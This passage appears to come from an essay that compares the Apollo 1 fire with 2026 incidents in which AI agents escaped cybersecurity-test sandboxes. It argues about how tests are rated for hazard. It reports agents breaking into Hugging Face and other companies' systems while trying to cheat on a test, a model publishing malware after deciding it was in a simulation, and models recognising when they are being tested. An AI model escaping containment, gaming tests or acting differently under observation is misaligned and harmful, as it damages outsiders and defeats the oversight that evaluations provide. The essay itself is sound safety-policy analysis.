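Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects this way of describing the attack. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that OpenAI neglected very basic engineering practices, and that talk of autonomy or intent helps it avoid responsibility. Klonick (2026) similarly warns in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. If they are right, the comparison with Apollo is closer, since Spacecraft 012 also burned because people neglected ordinary precautions.

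Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, takes a middle position in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. He writes that the system set itself no high-level goals and was only trying to cheat on a test, but he expects more incidents of the same kind.

Whether or not an agent has intentions, one that tries thousands of routes will find gaps that chance alone would rarely expose, so a sandbox that contained weaker agents may not contain stronger ones. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than you. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that other researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent a repeat. A fire does not search for gaps, and this difference is a reason for more caution in AI tests than a fire hazard would require.

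### The people at risk

The Apollo victims, Grissom, White and Chaffee, were taking part in the test. They knew the spacecraft and had the right to refuse to enter it, although they did not know how dangerous the cabin was. Hugging Face and the other companies had not agreed to take part in any test.

The 2026 AI incidents also did far less harm than the fire, which killed three astronauts. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Hobbhahn called the attack unintended and said it had caused real-world harm. Nobody died, so using the Apollo 1 deaths to convey how bad the incidents were exaggerates them. The comparison is fair only as an account of how the organisations misjudged their tests.

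When the people at risk are outsiders, the organisation running the test has less reason to be careful. NASA lost three of its own astronauts, a spacecraft and many months. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may bear only a small part of the loss unless the law holds it liable. It may also not know that a break-in has happened. Everyone at the launch pad knew about the fire within seconds, but Anthropic did not discover its earliest breach, in April, until late July.

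### Repeating the accident

NASA learned a lot by lighting fires in mock-ups. AI developers can copy a model exactly and run it again, an advantage NASA's engineers lacked because each fire used up some of the material they were testing. In September, OpenAI did something similar to NASA's burn tests when it had teams of agents try to break out of its own sandboxes.

Nylon burns the same way in a mock-up as in a real spacecraft, but an AI model may behave differently in a test. Chan told Axios that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes it hard to know how they would behave elsewhere. A model can also mistake the real world for a test, as when Mythos 5 published malware on the real internet after deciding that it was in a simulation. A replica of the internet that is too crude may therefore produce misleading results, while connecting a model to the real internet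 puts outsiders at risk again.

David Robinson, who used to lead transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, thinks the company relies too much on trial and error. In an essay excerpted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, he wrote that it needs "something much closer to perfection the first time". NASA never achieved that and still learned by trial and error after the fire, but it did much of this in empty mock-ups, where a failure hurt nobody.

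### One accident, chosen because people died

Apollo 1 is famous because its crew died. Few people remember the tests that engineers rated non-hazardous and that ended without incident, so the accident is almost no evidence of how often such ratings are wrong. Estimating that would require counting all the tests with the same rating, including the uneventful ones.

Anthropic's review comes closer to such a count. Six of the 141,006 runs it covered were harmful, or about one in 23,500, which supports the view that serious failures are rare. But all six depended on an internet connection left open by mistake, so the rate among runs with an open connection must have been higher. The average for all runs is therefore a misleading guide to the risk of the next test with a similar fault.

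The comparison can still be useful without a failure rate, because it describes a mistake that people can look for before an accident happens. They can check whether a rating considered what is in the test and whether it was made for an earlier system. But they cannot learn from Apollo 1 how much time and money those checks are worth, because that depends on how often ratings fail and how much harm follows.

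Perhaps no rating would have caught these accidents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called an accident "normal" when small faults combine in ways that nobody expects. Apollo 1 looks like one, since the oxygen, nylon, wiring and hatch were all familiar. But in both cases somebody had noticed an important part of the danger in time. Frank Hendel had described the danger of fire on the pad in 1964, and OpenAI's staff had seen agents on the internet in May.

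### If every test is hazardous

If KSC had rated every test hazardous, the rating would not have distinguished dangerous tests from safe ones. The safety offices, already struggling with procedures that arrived late, would have had far more to review. Firemen who stood by for every electrical check might well have become less alert.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* that calling a whole field "high-risk" can be a mistake, because tasks within one field may differ more than the fields do. Cybersecurity evaluations should not all have the same rating either, because they include both written questions about software flaws and long runs in which agents with their safeguards switched off attack software.

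A scale with several levels would avoid some of this. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, placed three of the 2026 incidents at Level 2 of its loss-of-control scale. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. Neither scale rates a test before it begins, though. A scale that did would give managers with a deadline a reason to argue that their test belonged just below the level that required a delay.

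After the fire, NASA automatically rated tests as hazardous only if they used pure oxygen, so the label kept its meaning. The concern that overuse would make the label meaningless is a good reason not to rate every AI evaluation as hazardous, but a much weaker reason to treat a test as routine when capable agents have tools, no safeguards and a possible route to the internet.
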